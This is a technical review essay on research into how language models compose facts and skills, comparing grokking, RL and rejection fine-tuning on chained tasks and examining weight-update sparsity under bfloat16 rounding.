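A network that has learned a general procedure for chaining facts should be able to apply it to facts it learns later. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning grokked networks with shared weights on 2,000 new single facts, along with old facts and old two-hop questions. When the new fact was the first hop, the networks often found the right bridge value and answered at once. When it was the second hop, they found the bridge value but failed to answer. To answer these questions, they needed either another long phase of grokking or many more examples that used the new facts in chains.

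This is surprising in networks that share weights, because the new fact should be available to the upper layers as soon as the lower ones have learned it. Sharing weights makes reuse possible, but the vector for the bridge entity must still resemble the input from which the network learned the fact, and short fine-tuning may not produce that resemblance. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues' looped network was exposed to its held-out facts throughout a long training run.

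He and colleagues also argue that grokking does not create a new way of reasoning. On their account, the path through the bridge value forms early in training for familiar facts, and the late gain in accuracy comes mostly from attaching more facts to it. When they included every held-out fact in some two-hop training examples, as both the first and the second hop, the network reached the same kind of solution in 300,000 steps, compared with over a million for ordinary grokking.

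Their evidence does not fully support the claim that the paths are identical. They counted a network as using the path if the logit lens found the bridge value in a middle layer. But Wang and colleagues had already found the bridge value in their network at a stage when it had very little influence on the answer, so finding it does not establish that the network uses it.

A negative result from the same measurement is more convincing, because He and colleagues could check it in another way. In one experiment they added two-hop examples that used the held-out facts only as second hops. Accuracy on new questions rose late and steeply, as in grokking, but the networks did not reach the correct answers by recovering the bridge value. They also could not chain new facts that they memorised during fine-tuning. A learning curve that looks like grokking is therefore poor evidence that a composition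 circuit has formed.

### Forcing the order in language models

The small networks learned all their facts from scratch. Balesni and colleagues tested whether existing language models could compose facts learned in fine-tuning. They invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the chains, the training data included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with written steps. For the other 243, the training data included only the individual facts, each worded 30 ways. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions for those 243 chains.

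All four models, among them Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was at chance. In the two models where it could be measured, the probability assigned to the right answer was also no higher than for randomly shuffled answers. If an unfavourable layer order were the only obstacle, accuracy would have been 50 per cent, far higher than it was.

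To remove the ordering problem, the researchers next taught Llama 3 8B the first facts by training only layers 0 to 12 and the second facts by training only layers 12 to 24. They then trained all the layers on two-hop questions, and ran the whole sequence twice. The model still could not answer new two-hop questions. The test has flaws, since training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts, and the final stage could have altered what the model learned in the earlier ones. Still, the result does not support the idea that facts need only be in the right layers for the model to combine them.

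The work of Zhang and colleagues suggests a reason. Layers 12 to 24 learned Hay's birthplace from text that contained the name "Hay". The two-hop question doesn't contain the name, so those layers receive the vector that the lower layers produce when they look up Russ's spouse. Balesni and colleagues propose much the same explanation, that a vector that is good for making the model output "Hay" may be poor for looking up facts about Hay.

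They also tried to make the model compute the bridge value by adding a training term that rewarded layer 10 for producing a vector that either predicted the bridge entity or resembled its input embedding. The model learned to do this for its training questions but not for new ones. It had apparently memorised a bridge value for each training question instead of using its knowledge of who was married to whom. The extra term also did not directly reward using the bridge value in a second lookup.

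Accuracy rose above zero when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. The first case may not involve composition, because "Russ" then directly predicts "Showing". In the second, the model can attend to both facts and doesn't need to retrieve anything from its weights.

The most informative experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B about 20 invented facts at a time, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and then asked it what year her favourite language was released. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. Without written steps, it answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions, just under a third of what it would have scored if it could combine every pair of facts it recalled.

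Fine-tuning in this experiment included no two-hop questions. It added a new fact for the first hop, so the mechanism that retrieved Scala's release year from an internal vector must already have been in the model. This is good evidence that composition sometimes requires neither a new mechanism nor new routing. Balesni et al. conclude that a model can combine two separately learned facts if one of them comes from pretraining, but they tested new facts only in the first hop. He et al. and Zhang et al. both found that a new fact is far harder to use in the second hop. The Llama result fits that pattern, perhaps because the model had already used facts about programming languages in many chains during pretraining.

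### Composition with no visible bridge value

Failures of this kind are also common outside artificial worlds. The compositionality gap, which Press and colleagues described in 2022 for the GPT-3 models, is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those where it can do every step separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it again on tasks such as going from a book to its author to the author's year of birth. The gap for Llama 3 was 72 per cent at 1 billion parameters and 39 per cent at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion. It was 49 per cent for GPT-4o and 18 per cent for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same period. But o4-mini could use up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answered, so its score does not measure composition in a single pass. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

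Khandelwal and Pavlick then used the logit lens to search for the bridge value in the compositions that Llama 3 3B got right. When the model had to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word. Given "bogus", for example, "authentic" appeared before "auténtico". When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared. In 82 per cent of individual questions, the signal for an intermediate value was either very weak or strong.

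Whether the bridge value appears depends on how the model represents the task. For each task, the researchers fitted a single geometric transformation (a "translation") from the input's embedding to the output vector of the final answer. The better this transformation worked on new examples, the less sign there was of a bridge value (r² = 0.65). Other models gave similar results. If one transformation takes the model most of the way from film to year, finding the director is less necessary. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the bridge value appeared, so both the direct and the two-step methods can produce right answers.

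A bridge value might be present in a form that the logit lens cannot read, so the researchers repeated the analysis with another decoding method and also intervened on the intermediate values. Both checks supported the distinction. Because the researchers studied finished models, their results do not show what training changed. The results do complicate any comparison of circuits, since a model may answer g(f(x)) correctly without using the mechanism that computes f or the one that computes g. A circuit that differs from both could therefore be a shortcut from pretraining rather than something that later training built.

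### When the facts are in the prompt

When both facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't need to have stored them and only has to route information between them. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on prompts containing five chains. A chain might state that A is the father of B and, later, that B is the father of C. The question then names A, and the answer is C.

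For roughly the first 400 steps, the network learned to guess by dividing its prediction evenly among the five final names, such as C. It could distinguish these from bridge names, such as B, because a bridge name occurs in two statements and its contributions cancelled out. At around step 800, it switched abruptly to what Guo and colleagues call a sequential query. The first layer stores with each name the name it followed, so A is stored with B, and B with C. The second layer uses the A in the question to find B, and copies it. The third layer uses B to find C in the same way. The MLP layers contribute almost nothing.

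The researchers reproduced the switch with a model that has just three parameters. The strengths of the three steps are

w₁ = S(α, N), w₂ = S(βw₁, 2N), w₃ = S(γw₁w₂, 2N), where S(u, M) = eᵘ/(eᵘ + M)

Here α, β and γ measure how strongly each layer attends to the right position, and N reflects the length of the prompt. The third step depends on the product of the first two, so improving any one layer helps little until the others have begun to work. When Guo and colleagues trained the three parameters, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped as all three rose together.

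Much of this transition is rerouting in the strict sense. The first layer does the same job before and after. In both phases, the third-layer head copies information from the final names it attends to, which makes those names more likely as the output. The main change in that layer is that the head now attends to one final name instead of all of them. But the network also had to learn to use the second layer to match the name in the question against the records, which no head had done before.

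Guo and colleagues found the same contrast in the behaviour of Llama2-7B. With one chain in the prompt, it usually answered correctly. Adding a second, irrelevant chain halved the probability of the right answer, as would happen if the model were guessing between the two. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one irrelevant chain each, it answered well even with four, which suggests that it had learned to follow links and not just to tell two chains apart. Rerouting explains such fast learning better than building new lookups does, especially since pretrained models already have heads that find an earlier occurrence of a name and copy what came after it. But the researchers inferred the mechanism from the model's answers and did not trace it through the model's heads.

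Large-scale pretraining doesn't reliably produce this routing. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch, most of them on 1 trillion tokens of text. In one test, the models read three people's birth years, then read that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and had to give the birth year of one of those others. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3 per cent, and almost every model stayed within 5 points of that. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 per cent, but most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came between the statements.

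The same models scored at least 99 per cent when the prompt stated the year directly and contained no unrelated text, so they could do a single lookup. Missing copies of facts cannot explain the two-hop failure, because the two-hop prompt was only about 100 tokens long and contained all the facts. These models had not learned to use the result of one lookup in another.

Allen-Zhu argues that basic skills like two-hop reasoning are hard to add after pretraining, and recommends including two-hop examples early in the pretraining data. He bases this on his earlier experiments with other skills, such as correcting errors in mathematical solutions, where fine-tuning succeeded only when it lasted about as long as pretraining. Guo and colleagues' result suggests otherwise, at least for prompts that follow a fixed template. Allen-Zhu tested his models before any post-training, so it is unclear whether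 a thousand examples would be enough for them too.

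## Training runs where the separate skills are known in advance

Researchers can judge what post-training adds more easily when they know which skills a model already has. They can teach it a set of primitive skills one at a time, then train it on some combinations and withhold the rest. Twenty-five functions give 600 ordered pairs of different functions, so a model that solves withheld pairs has probably not memorised them. Most of the studies below follow this design. They all let the model write out its steps, so having too few layers is unlikely to explain a failure. A model that already has the primitive skills mainly has to learn to control their sequence.

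### Twenty-five string functions

Yuan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) worked with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 25 string functions that do things like remove vowels, double every character or interleave two strings. They gave each function a meaningless name, such as func_16, so the model could not guess what it did from its name.

In the first stage of training, the researchers gave the model the code of a single function and asked it to predict the output for a string of three to ten letters. The model answered each of 50,000 such problems ten times. The researchers dropped the problems it always got right, kept its correct answers to the others, and deleted the code from the prompts. Fine-tuning on these examples, about 116,000 in all, taught the model what each named function did. Training a model on its own correct answers in this way is called rejection fine-tuning (RFT).

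In the second stage, the prompts identified functions only by name, as in func_2(func_16(x)). The researchers divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on combinations from one group and tested it on combinations from the other. The model had therefore learned every function in the test but had not been trained on combinations of them in either stage. For reinforcement learning (RL), the model made 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned a reward only if its final string was correct. The algorithm, a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the attempts at a problem and makes the better ones more likely.

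RL on single functions did little to improve composition. Accuracy peaked at about 90 per cent on single functions but stayed below 25 per cent on pairs and close to zero on longer chains. After RL on pairs, the model solved 64 per cent of the withheld pairs. Its accuracy also rose from 5 to about 30 per cent on chains of three functions and from 1 to 15 per cent on chains of four, although no training problem had combined more than two.

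Giving the starting model more attempts did not help it catch up on hard problems. On chains of five functions, a model trained by RL on both single functions and pairs beat the starting model by 4 percentage points when each had one attempt, and by about 25 points when each had 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the gap shrank as the number of attempts grew. Yuan and colleagues argue that researchers who think RL only makes existing solutions more likely have mostly tested it on easier problems like these.

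### How the answers changed

Yuan and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the models' answers to three-function problems. Before the second stage, more than half of the answers ignored the composition, for example by analysing only one function, and over 35 per cent misunderstood how the functions fitted together. RL on single functions changed this pattern little. After RL on pairs, no answers ignored the composition and 28.1 per cent were correct. The most common error, at 55 per cent, was now to follow the structure but get one of the functions wrong.

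If 55 per cent is a share of all answers, about 83 per cent of answers followed the structure, and a third of those applied all three functions correctly. That corresponds to roughly 70 per cent accuracy per function, since 0.7³ is about 0.34. By this point, errors in individual functions caused more wrong answers than failures to chain them.

In one published answer, the model trained on pairs initially failed to use the bridge value. The task was to remove the vowels from "htoek", double every character of the result, and then alternate lower and upper case. The model correctly found "htk", but then doubled the original string and got "hhttooeekk". Later in the same answer, it doubled "htk" instead and reached the correct result, "hHtTkK". It could perform all three functions, but it first chose the wrong string to double.

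RFT on the same pairs worked much less well. The model solved 15 per cent of withheld pairs and never more than 2.6 per cent of three-function chains, and its errors resembled those of the starting model. One reason may be that a correct final string doesn't guarantee a sound method. A function that removes adjacent duplicates leaves many short strings unchanged, so an answer that skips it can still be right. RFT trains the model to imitate the whole answer, including the shortcut. RL also rewards such an answer, but it discourages the same shortcut on problems where it leads to a wrong answer.

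Abdulsalam and colleagues observed this difference directly in their symbol-rewriting network because they could check every written step against the grammar's rules. Both methods produced steps that went beyond the original rules, but most of those from RFT were invalid, while RL increasingly produced valid ones.

Hahn and Goyal's models learned only by next-token prediction and could still chain functions that had never appeared together in training, provided that examples in the prompt showed the intermediate result. The failure of RFT therefore does not rule out teaching composition through next-token training. In RFT, Yuan and colleagues' model imitated its own answers, which rarely contained a good example of chaining.

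### Transfer to a second task

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether composition learned on strings helps with arithmetic. The arithmetic task was the game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 − 14 + 18 to reach 99. They fine-tuned a model on the primitive skills of both tasks and then trained it with RL on strings alone.

Before RL, the model fine-tuned on Countdown solved about 17 per cent of problems with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised that to about 20 per cent, and RL that included pairs of functions raised it to 35 per cent. With four numbers, the model trained on pairs solved about 6 per cent and the others almost none. A model that had the same RL on strings but no fine-tuning on Countdown failed completely. Practice at composition therefore helped only if the model also had the primitives of the new task.

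*How does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora) represents each Countdown solution as a tree, in which a part such as 95 − 14 is a subtask that other solutions can reuse. After RL, models succeeded with larger trees and with tree shapes that had not occurred in training. This suggests that they had learned to recombine subtasks, not only to extend a familiar pattern.

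### Why RL sometimes adds nothing

*Select and Improve* reports a failure under apparently similar conditions. Its experiments used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and arithmetic modulo 11 with arbitrary symbols in place of numbers. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. In a composed problem, the answer to one part feeds into the next. For example, 5 × x₁ = 5 gives x₁ = 1, which the model then needs to solve x₂ + x₁ = 1.

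RL on problems with three to five parts brought large gains when the SFT data contained two-part problems, but none when it contained only separate problems. The researchers acknowledge that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues', but the two experiments differed in many ways.

| | Yuan and colleagues | *Select and Improve* |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 8 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
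| Fine-tuning before RL | About 116,000 of the model's own answers, 2 passes | 2,048 solutions in fixed formats, 20 passes |
| Composed problems in RL | 50,000 with two functions each | 1,024 with three to five parts each |
| Attempts per problem | 16 | 8 |
| Penalty for departing from the starting model | No | Yes |
| Effect of RL with no composed examples beforehand | Large gain | No gain |

The most likely explanation is that RL in *Select and Improve* had too few successes to learn from. GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. If all problems were equally hard, a model that solved 15 per cent of pairs, as the RFT model did, would succeed at least once in 16 attempts about 93 per cent of the time. But a model that solved one in a thousand of the longer chains would succeed at least once in eight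 attempts less than 1 per cent of the time.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* expresses the same idea mathematically. Let p be the share of attempts that contain a useful step, such as carrying the first answer into the second part. Let Δ be the difference in success rate between attempts with the step and attempts without it. The step is then more common among successful attempts than among all attempts, by an amount proportional to

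p(1 − p)Δ

When p is zero, this amount is zero, no matter how useful the step would be. On this account, the two-part SFT examples mattered because they made the model carry answers forward at least occasionally. A good test would be to run RL on two-part problems from the checkpoint trained without composed examples, but the RL problems in the experiment all had three or more parts.

Earlier training may have mattered too. Nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x)) are common in computer code, so Llama's pretraining data probably included many of them. The Qwen model was trained on its SFT solutions 20 times. When the two-part problems were left out, none of these solutions used the answer to one problem in another, which may have made the model less likely to do so.

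Abdulsalam and colleagues could test the influence of pretraining because they controlled all of it. Their network learned to expand symbols into strings and contract strings back into symbols, and the RL problems required contraction. In some versions of the pretraining data, one contraction tended to follow another. In a control version, contractions were just as frequent but less often consecutive. The network pretrained on the control data developed far fewer valid combined steps during RL, which means it needed to have seen contractions used in sequence as well as practiced them.

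It is also unclear whether the model in *Select and Improve* was learning composition from scratch. Even its ordinary problems required two to five operations, each applied to the result of the one before. RL extended these chains easily. One version of the model, which had learned to work backwards from the result, improved from 38.9 to 96.0 per cent at finding the starting number in chains of six to nine operations. This model could already compose before RL if the primitive skills are addition and multiplication, but not if each whole problem counts as a primitive. The disagreement with Yuan and colleagues is therefore partly about how large a unit counts as a primitive skill.

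### Steps that disappear from the text

In most of these experiments, the model learns to write bridge values down, but Abdulsalam and colleagues' network learned to leave them out. It had to contract a string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, and on the harder problems, a solution that applied one rule at a time exceeded that limit. Before RL, the network solved no problems in the two hardest classes, where such solutions exceeded the limit by the most. It might have been able to finish them with more space, but it could not produce a solution short enough to fit.

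RL first made the network better at applying single rules. After about 5,000 iterations, it began to combine rules, contracting "bae" to "a" without first writing "bc". By about 12,500 iterations, combined steps outnumbered single-rule steps, and by the end most combined steps used combinations the network had used before.

The composition had moved from the text into the computation behind a single written step. The network might work out "bc" internally and then contract it, which would be latent composition. Or it might have stored "bae → a" as a separate rule, which would make the bridge value unnecessary. The written steps are the same in both cases.

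A second experiment made simple memorisation less likely. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits one gate at a time and then gave it RL under a similar length limit. They tested it on four classes of circuit, all too large to simplify gate by gate. With 16 attempts per circuit, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits in each class, from easiest to hardest. Before RL, the model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts.

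Variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model could not rely on fixed strings. It also learned to reduce X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) to X, which it did correctly in seven of nine circuits. Y ⊕ Y is always false, so the whole expression equals X. Neither the fine-tuning examples nor the RL problems had required this shortcut. The results are consistent with the model carrying out both simplifications internally, or with it having learned a more general rule for removing parts of a circuit whose value never changes.

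### Practising the parts or the whole

A model that practises only separate skills tends to be poor at combining them. *OMEGA* used RL to train models on pairs of mathematical skills but excluded every problem that needed both. The models often scored above 69 per cent on each skill, but this success carried over to combined problems only when the skills were closely related. Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the lack of combined problems in training, and their own results after RL on single functions support this explanation.

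He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared practice on single operations with practice on sequences of operations, using data structures such as arrays and search trees. A single operation might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed problem might continue by deleting position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on each kind of problem, for the same number of steps.

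Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and kept or improved performance on single operations. Training on single operations helped little with sequences, especially those that mixed insertions and deletions. The same asymmetry appeared in two other models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Models trained with SFT on computer-generated worked solutions to mixed sequences did well on problems of the size they had trained on but much worse on larger ones, where RL did better.

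The asymmetry need not mean that sequences call for a separate mechanism. He, Li and colleagues prove that the probability of failing a sequence of T operations is at most

C × ε

where ε is the error rate on single operations, measured on inputs like those in training. The factor C depends on how well that training covers what happens in sequences. For each situation, one adds up how often it arises across the T steps and divides by how often it arises in the single-operation training. C is the largest of these ratios and is never less than T.

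Suppose the model gets 2 per cent of single operations wrong and a sequence has ten steps. If training covers the situations perfectly, C is 10 and the failure rate is at most 20 per cent. If one situation is five times as common in sequences as in training, C is at least 50, and the bound reaches 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. A model could therefore be able to pass results from one step to the next and still fail, because it is unreliable on the inputs that sequences produce. Training on sequences would help by making single operations more reliable on those inputs.

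This explanation is less convincing for one of their tasks, building a segment tree, in which the model works through separate branches and then merges their results. Every version of the model performed single operations almost perfectly. On whole trees, the version trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero accuracy as the problems grew, while the one trained on whole trees did much better. To merge two branches, a model has to find results further back in its own output and match them correctly, which single operations never require.

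### Withholding a skill or a route

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* separates practice with functions from practice with the connections between them. The researchers took 24 of Yuan and colleagues' string functions and added ten routing patterns, which specify which earlier outputs a function receives. For example, the third function in a chain might receive only the first function's output, or the first and second functions' outputs joined together.

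After SFT on chains of three, the model solved 4.8 per cent of new chains of four. RL on single functions and routing patterns raised this to 14.8 per cent, and RL on chains of three raised it to 42.6 per cent. RL on chains also greatly improved accuracy on functions used alone, which the model had never practised separately.

The researchers then removed eight functions that SFT had covered from the RL data. The model became worse at chains that contained those functions. Adding them back as single-function problems did not help much with longer chains, but adding chains that contained them did. Removing one routing pattern also lowered accuracy on chains that needed it, and adding short chains with that pattern largely restored the accuracy.

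These results qualify Yuan and colleagues' finding that composition carries over to functions RL never combined, because a model does better if it has also practised composing those functions. If RL taught only a general procedure for passing on results, refreshing the missing functions one at a time should have been enough. Some of what RL teaches may be specific to each function, or the model may need practice with the unusual inputs that functions receive in a chain, such as long strings with repeated letters. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

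### From transfer to mechanism

Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that RL taught the model something largely separate from the primitives. A special connection from func_16 to func_2 would not help with functions from the other group, and still less with Countdown. A general procedure for applying the next operation to the latest result, whatever the operation, would help with both, but only if the model already had the primitives. That requirement is consistent with the failure of the model that had no Countdown training.

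Transfer to new functions is evidence of how widely the model can use what it learned, but not of whether the network had the machinery before RL. RL might have built a new component that tracks which functions in a nested expression remain to be applied, and that component would transfer just as well as a rerouted old one.

RL may also have taught the model very little. The first stage used only single-function problems, so it could have trained Llama to stop after one function. At that point, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the composition, which fits such a habit. If so, RL on pairs only had to break that habit so the model could use what it already knew about nested calls from code. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that learning is hard to separate from amplification in a model with such extensive pretraining. The large gap at 1,024 attempts makes simple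 amplification less plausible for long chains, but a small increase in the chance of continuing correctly at each step can have a large effect over five functions.

Transfer also doesn't show that the primitives stayed the same. The model learned all 25 functions together and in the same format, so they probably share components, such as those that read the argument or spell out the result. RL on one group of functions could improve these shared components and so help the other group. The transfer would then look like a general ability to combine skills, even though it came from a change to the skills themselves.

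The Countdown result is open to further explanations. Countdown doesn't specify a sequence of operations, so the model has to search for one. RL on pairs might have taught it to write longer answers or to check its work, and either could help it search. RL on single functions controls well for the general effects of RL, but not for habits that only longer problems encourage. The model could also solve 17 per cent of three-number problems before any RL, so it already had some ability to combine operations.

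None of the main experiments in these studies examined a network's internals to find the cause. Yuan and colleagues analysed answers, and Abdulsalam and colleagues checked written steps. The "mechanisms" in *Select and Improve* are patterns of behaviour, and its claim that RL routes problems to strategies means that the model learns whether to work forwards or backwards on a given problem. The theorems in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* concern only what one can infer from the distribution of written solutions.

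Yuan and colleagues' models would suit an internal comparison. The model trained on single functions and the one trained on pairs started from the same checkpoint, received the same kind of RL, and differed mainly in whether their training problems involved composition. If the components that apply a withheld function work the same way in both models, and only the components that select its input differ, that would be direct evidence of rerouting.

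## How much of the weights changes

The simplest way to compare two checkpoints internally is to subtract one set of weights from the other. When researchers did this for models trained with RL, most of the weights appeared unchanged. But the number of changed weights depends heavily on how computers store them, and it is a poor guide to what the changes do, so it is weak evidence that RL only rerouted existing circuits.

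### Counting the unchanged weights

Let θ⁰ be a model's weights before training, θ¹ its weights afterwards, and n the number of weights. Update sparsity is

sparsity(θ⁰, θ¹) = 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n

where ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. If training changes 2 billion of a model's 8 billion weights, the sparsity is 0.75, or 75 per cent. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, treated a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 10⁻⁵.

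In the paper's main comparison of ten publicly released models, RL left between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights unchanged. SFT left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. Even after more than 8,000 steps of RL, DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86.0 per cent of its weights unchanged. "RL" is a broad label here, since six of the ten models learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers and did not generate new ones during training.

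Nearly every matrix, across layers and component types, had a similar share of changed weights, except the small normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The changes were not concentrated in the query and key matrices, which set the positions that attention heads attend to, although one might expect them to be if rerouting mainly alters those matrices.

The updates also had more than 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A high rank rules out an edit confined to a few directions, but it doesn't require many entries to change. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can have full rank with non-zero entries only on its diagonal, which holds 0.02 per cent of the entries. Random changes scattered across a fifth of the entries would almost always have full rank.

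The difference between RL and SFT in how much of the weights changed depended on the training text. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, which is a form of SFT, 91.2 per cent of the weights stayed the same. Preference training on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7 per cent unchanged. A model needs little adjustment to become more likely to write text that it would probably have written anyway.

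In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with string functions, rejection fine-tuning and RL both trained the model on its own answers, so both probably produced sparse updates. But only RL taught the model to chain functions well, which limits what we can infer about composition from sparsity.

### Training only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model twice to test whether the changed weights were enough on their own. They recorded which weights differed after an ordinary run, then repeated the training from the starting checkpoint with all the other weights frozen. They did this with DPO, a preference method, and PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps.

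The restricted models did at least as well as the originals. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the restricted PRIME model scored 72.2 per cent, compared with 69.8 per cent after full training. The two versions also had nearly the same weights, with 94.0 per cent matching for DPO and 90.5 per cent for PRIME. With a looser tolerance of 10⁻⁴, all the weights matched.

The agreement is less striking than it looks, because the frozen weights were bound to match. If they made up about 80 per cent of the model, as in many of the released checkpoints, then 70 per cent of the trained weights matched for DPO and just over half for PRIME. The looser tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is also large for runs with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A weight that moved by 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the same direction at every step would take 200 steps to move that far.

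The experiment shows that the remaining weights did not need to change. It cannot show whether the trained weights learned a new mechanism or rerouted an existing one, since either could fit in a fifth of the weights.

Separate runs also changed many of the same weights. When only the random seed differed, 60.5 per cent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other. Chance would give 36.7 per cent, the share of all weights that the other run changed. Overlap stayed above chance when the data and algorithm also differed. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork. That would fit the rerouting account, because different runs would be adjusting the same existing parts. But numerical rounding could also produce some of the overlap.

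### What 16 bits can hide

Language models usually run with weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format precise to only two or three significant digits. The gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number, so a larger weight needs a larger update to change its stored value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) puts the threshold at roughly |w|/256 for a weight w.

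A typical weight in the models they examined is about 0.01, so its threshold is

0.01 / 256 ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻⁵

The learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical value for RL. Adam, the standard optimiser, scales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so one step usually moves a weight by about the learning rate, however large the gradient is. The step in this example is therefore 13 times too small to change the weight. Only weights smaller than 256 × 3 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.0008, would normally change in a single step, and at least 94.8 per cent of the weights in each of the five models were larger than that.

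Training normally keeps a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, where the small steps add up. After about 13 steps in the same direction, a weight of 0.01 has moved far enough to change its 16-bit value, but if its steps up and down cancel out, that value may never change. An "unchanged" weight at the end of training is therefore one that has moved by less than roughly 0.4 per cent of its size.

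*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the 32-bit and 16-bit copies of the weights while training a 30-billion-parameter model. Between consecutive transfers of weights to the answer-generating system, over 99.4 per cent of the 32-bit weights changed, but only 0.6 to 0.7 per cent of the 16-bit ones did. In one run, the share that changed varied with the format alone, from 2.4 per cent in FP16, another 16-bit format with finer precision, to 0.07 per cent in an 8-bit format.

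These figures cover short intervals, so they are not comparable with Mukherjee and colleagues' figures for whole runs.

| Source | Interval | A weight counts as unchanged if | Share unchanged during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Whole run | It moved by at most 10⁻⁵ | 68.5–96.0% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | One step | Its 16-bit value is the same | About 99% |
| Hu and colleagues | One transfer to the next | Its 16-bit value is the same | 99.3–99.4% |
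| Hu and colleagues | One transfer to the next | Its 32-bit value is the same | 0.3–0.6% |

Mukherjee and colleagues' fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ also distorts the count of unchanged weights. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 10⁻⁵ apart, so a weight can take a new stored value and still count as unchanged. In their appendix, one model trained with PPO, another RL algorithm, had 80.8 per cent of its weights unchanged at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, but 52.5 per cent at 10⁻⁸.

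The sparsity is real despite the rounding, because changes that remain in the 32-bit copy don't affect the answers of a model that runs on 16-bit weights. But rounding undermines the idea that training acts on only a small set of weights. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step. They also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that training entirely in 32 bits eliminates the sparsity. If the same kind of training can produce a sparse or a dense update depending on the number format, we can't infer from sparsity which kind of mechanism the model learned.

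### Where the visible changes land

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, accept much of this objection but argue that precision cannot be the whole explanation. They recounted the changes using a test equivalent to checking whether each stored bfloat16 value is exactly the same. In the models they examined, RL left between 36 and 92 per cent of weights unchanged, and SFT left between 0.6 and 18.8 per cent. RL therefore still changed fewer weights than SFT, although the share it left unchanged was often lower than Mukherjee and colleagues had reported.

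The share of weights counted as unchanged depends heavily on the test, as two studies of the same model show. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL on mathematics, Zhu and colleagues report that 53.8 per cent of the weights were unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the fixed tolerance and reports 77.4 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues' main argument is that the visible changes fall in consistent places. They compared five models trained from the same checkpoint on different data and with different versions of RL. For the query matrix in one layer, they divided the number of weights that changed in both models of a pair by the number that changed in either. This ratio averaged 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along rows or columns of the matrices, which random rounding would not produce. They argue that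 because the 32-bit copy accumulates small steps, some persistent bias must be keeping the larger changes in certain places.

Zhu and colleagues trace this bias to the structure of the pretrained weights. Any weight matrix has a set of directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix amplifies inputs along it. They call the weights that contribute most to the strongest directions principal weights. RL changed principal weights less often than chance would predict and barely rotated the strongest directions. SFT rotated these directions more and altered their singular values.

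On their account, RL makes small changes because it learns from answers that the current model is already likely to produce. The structure of the pretrained weights then steers these changes away from the principal directions, and rounding hides the smallest ones. A standard bound explains part of the stability of the singular values. If ΔW is the update to a matrix, no singular value can change by more than ‖ΔW‖₂, the largest factor by which the update can amplify an input. A small update therefore barely changes the singular values, whichever directions it affects.

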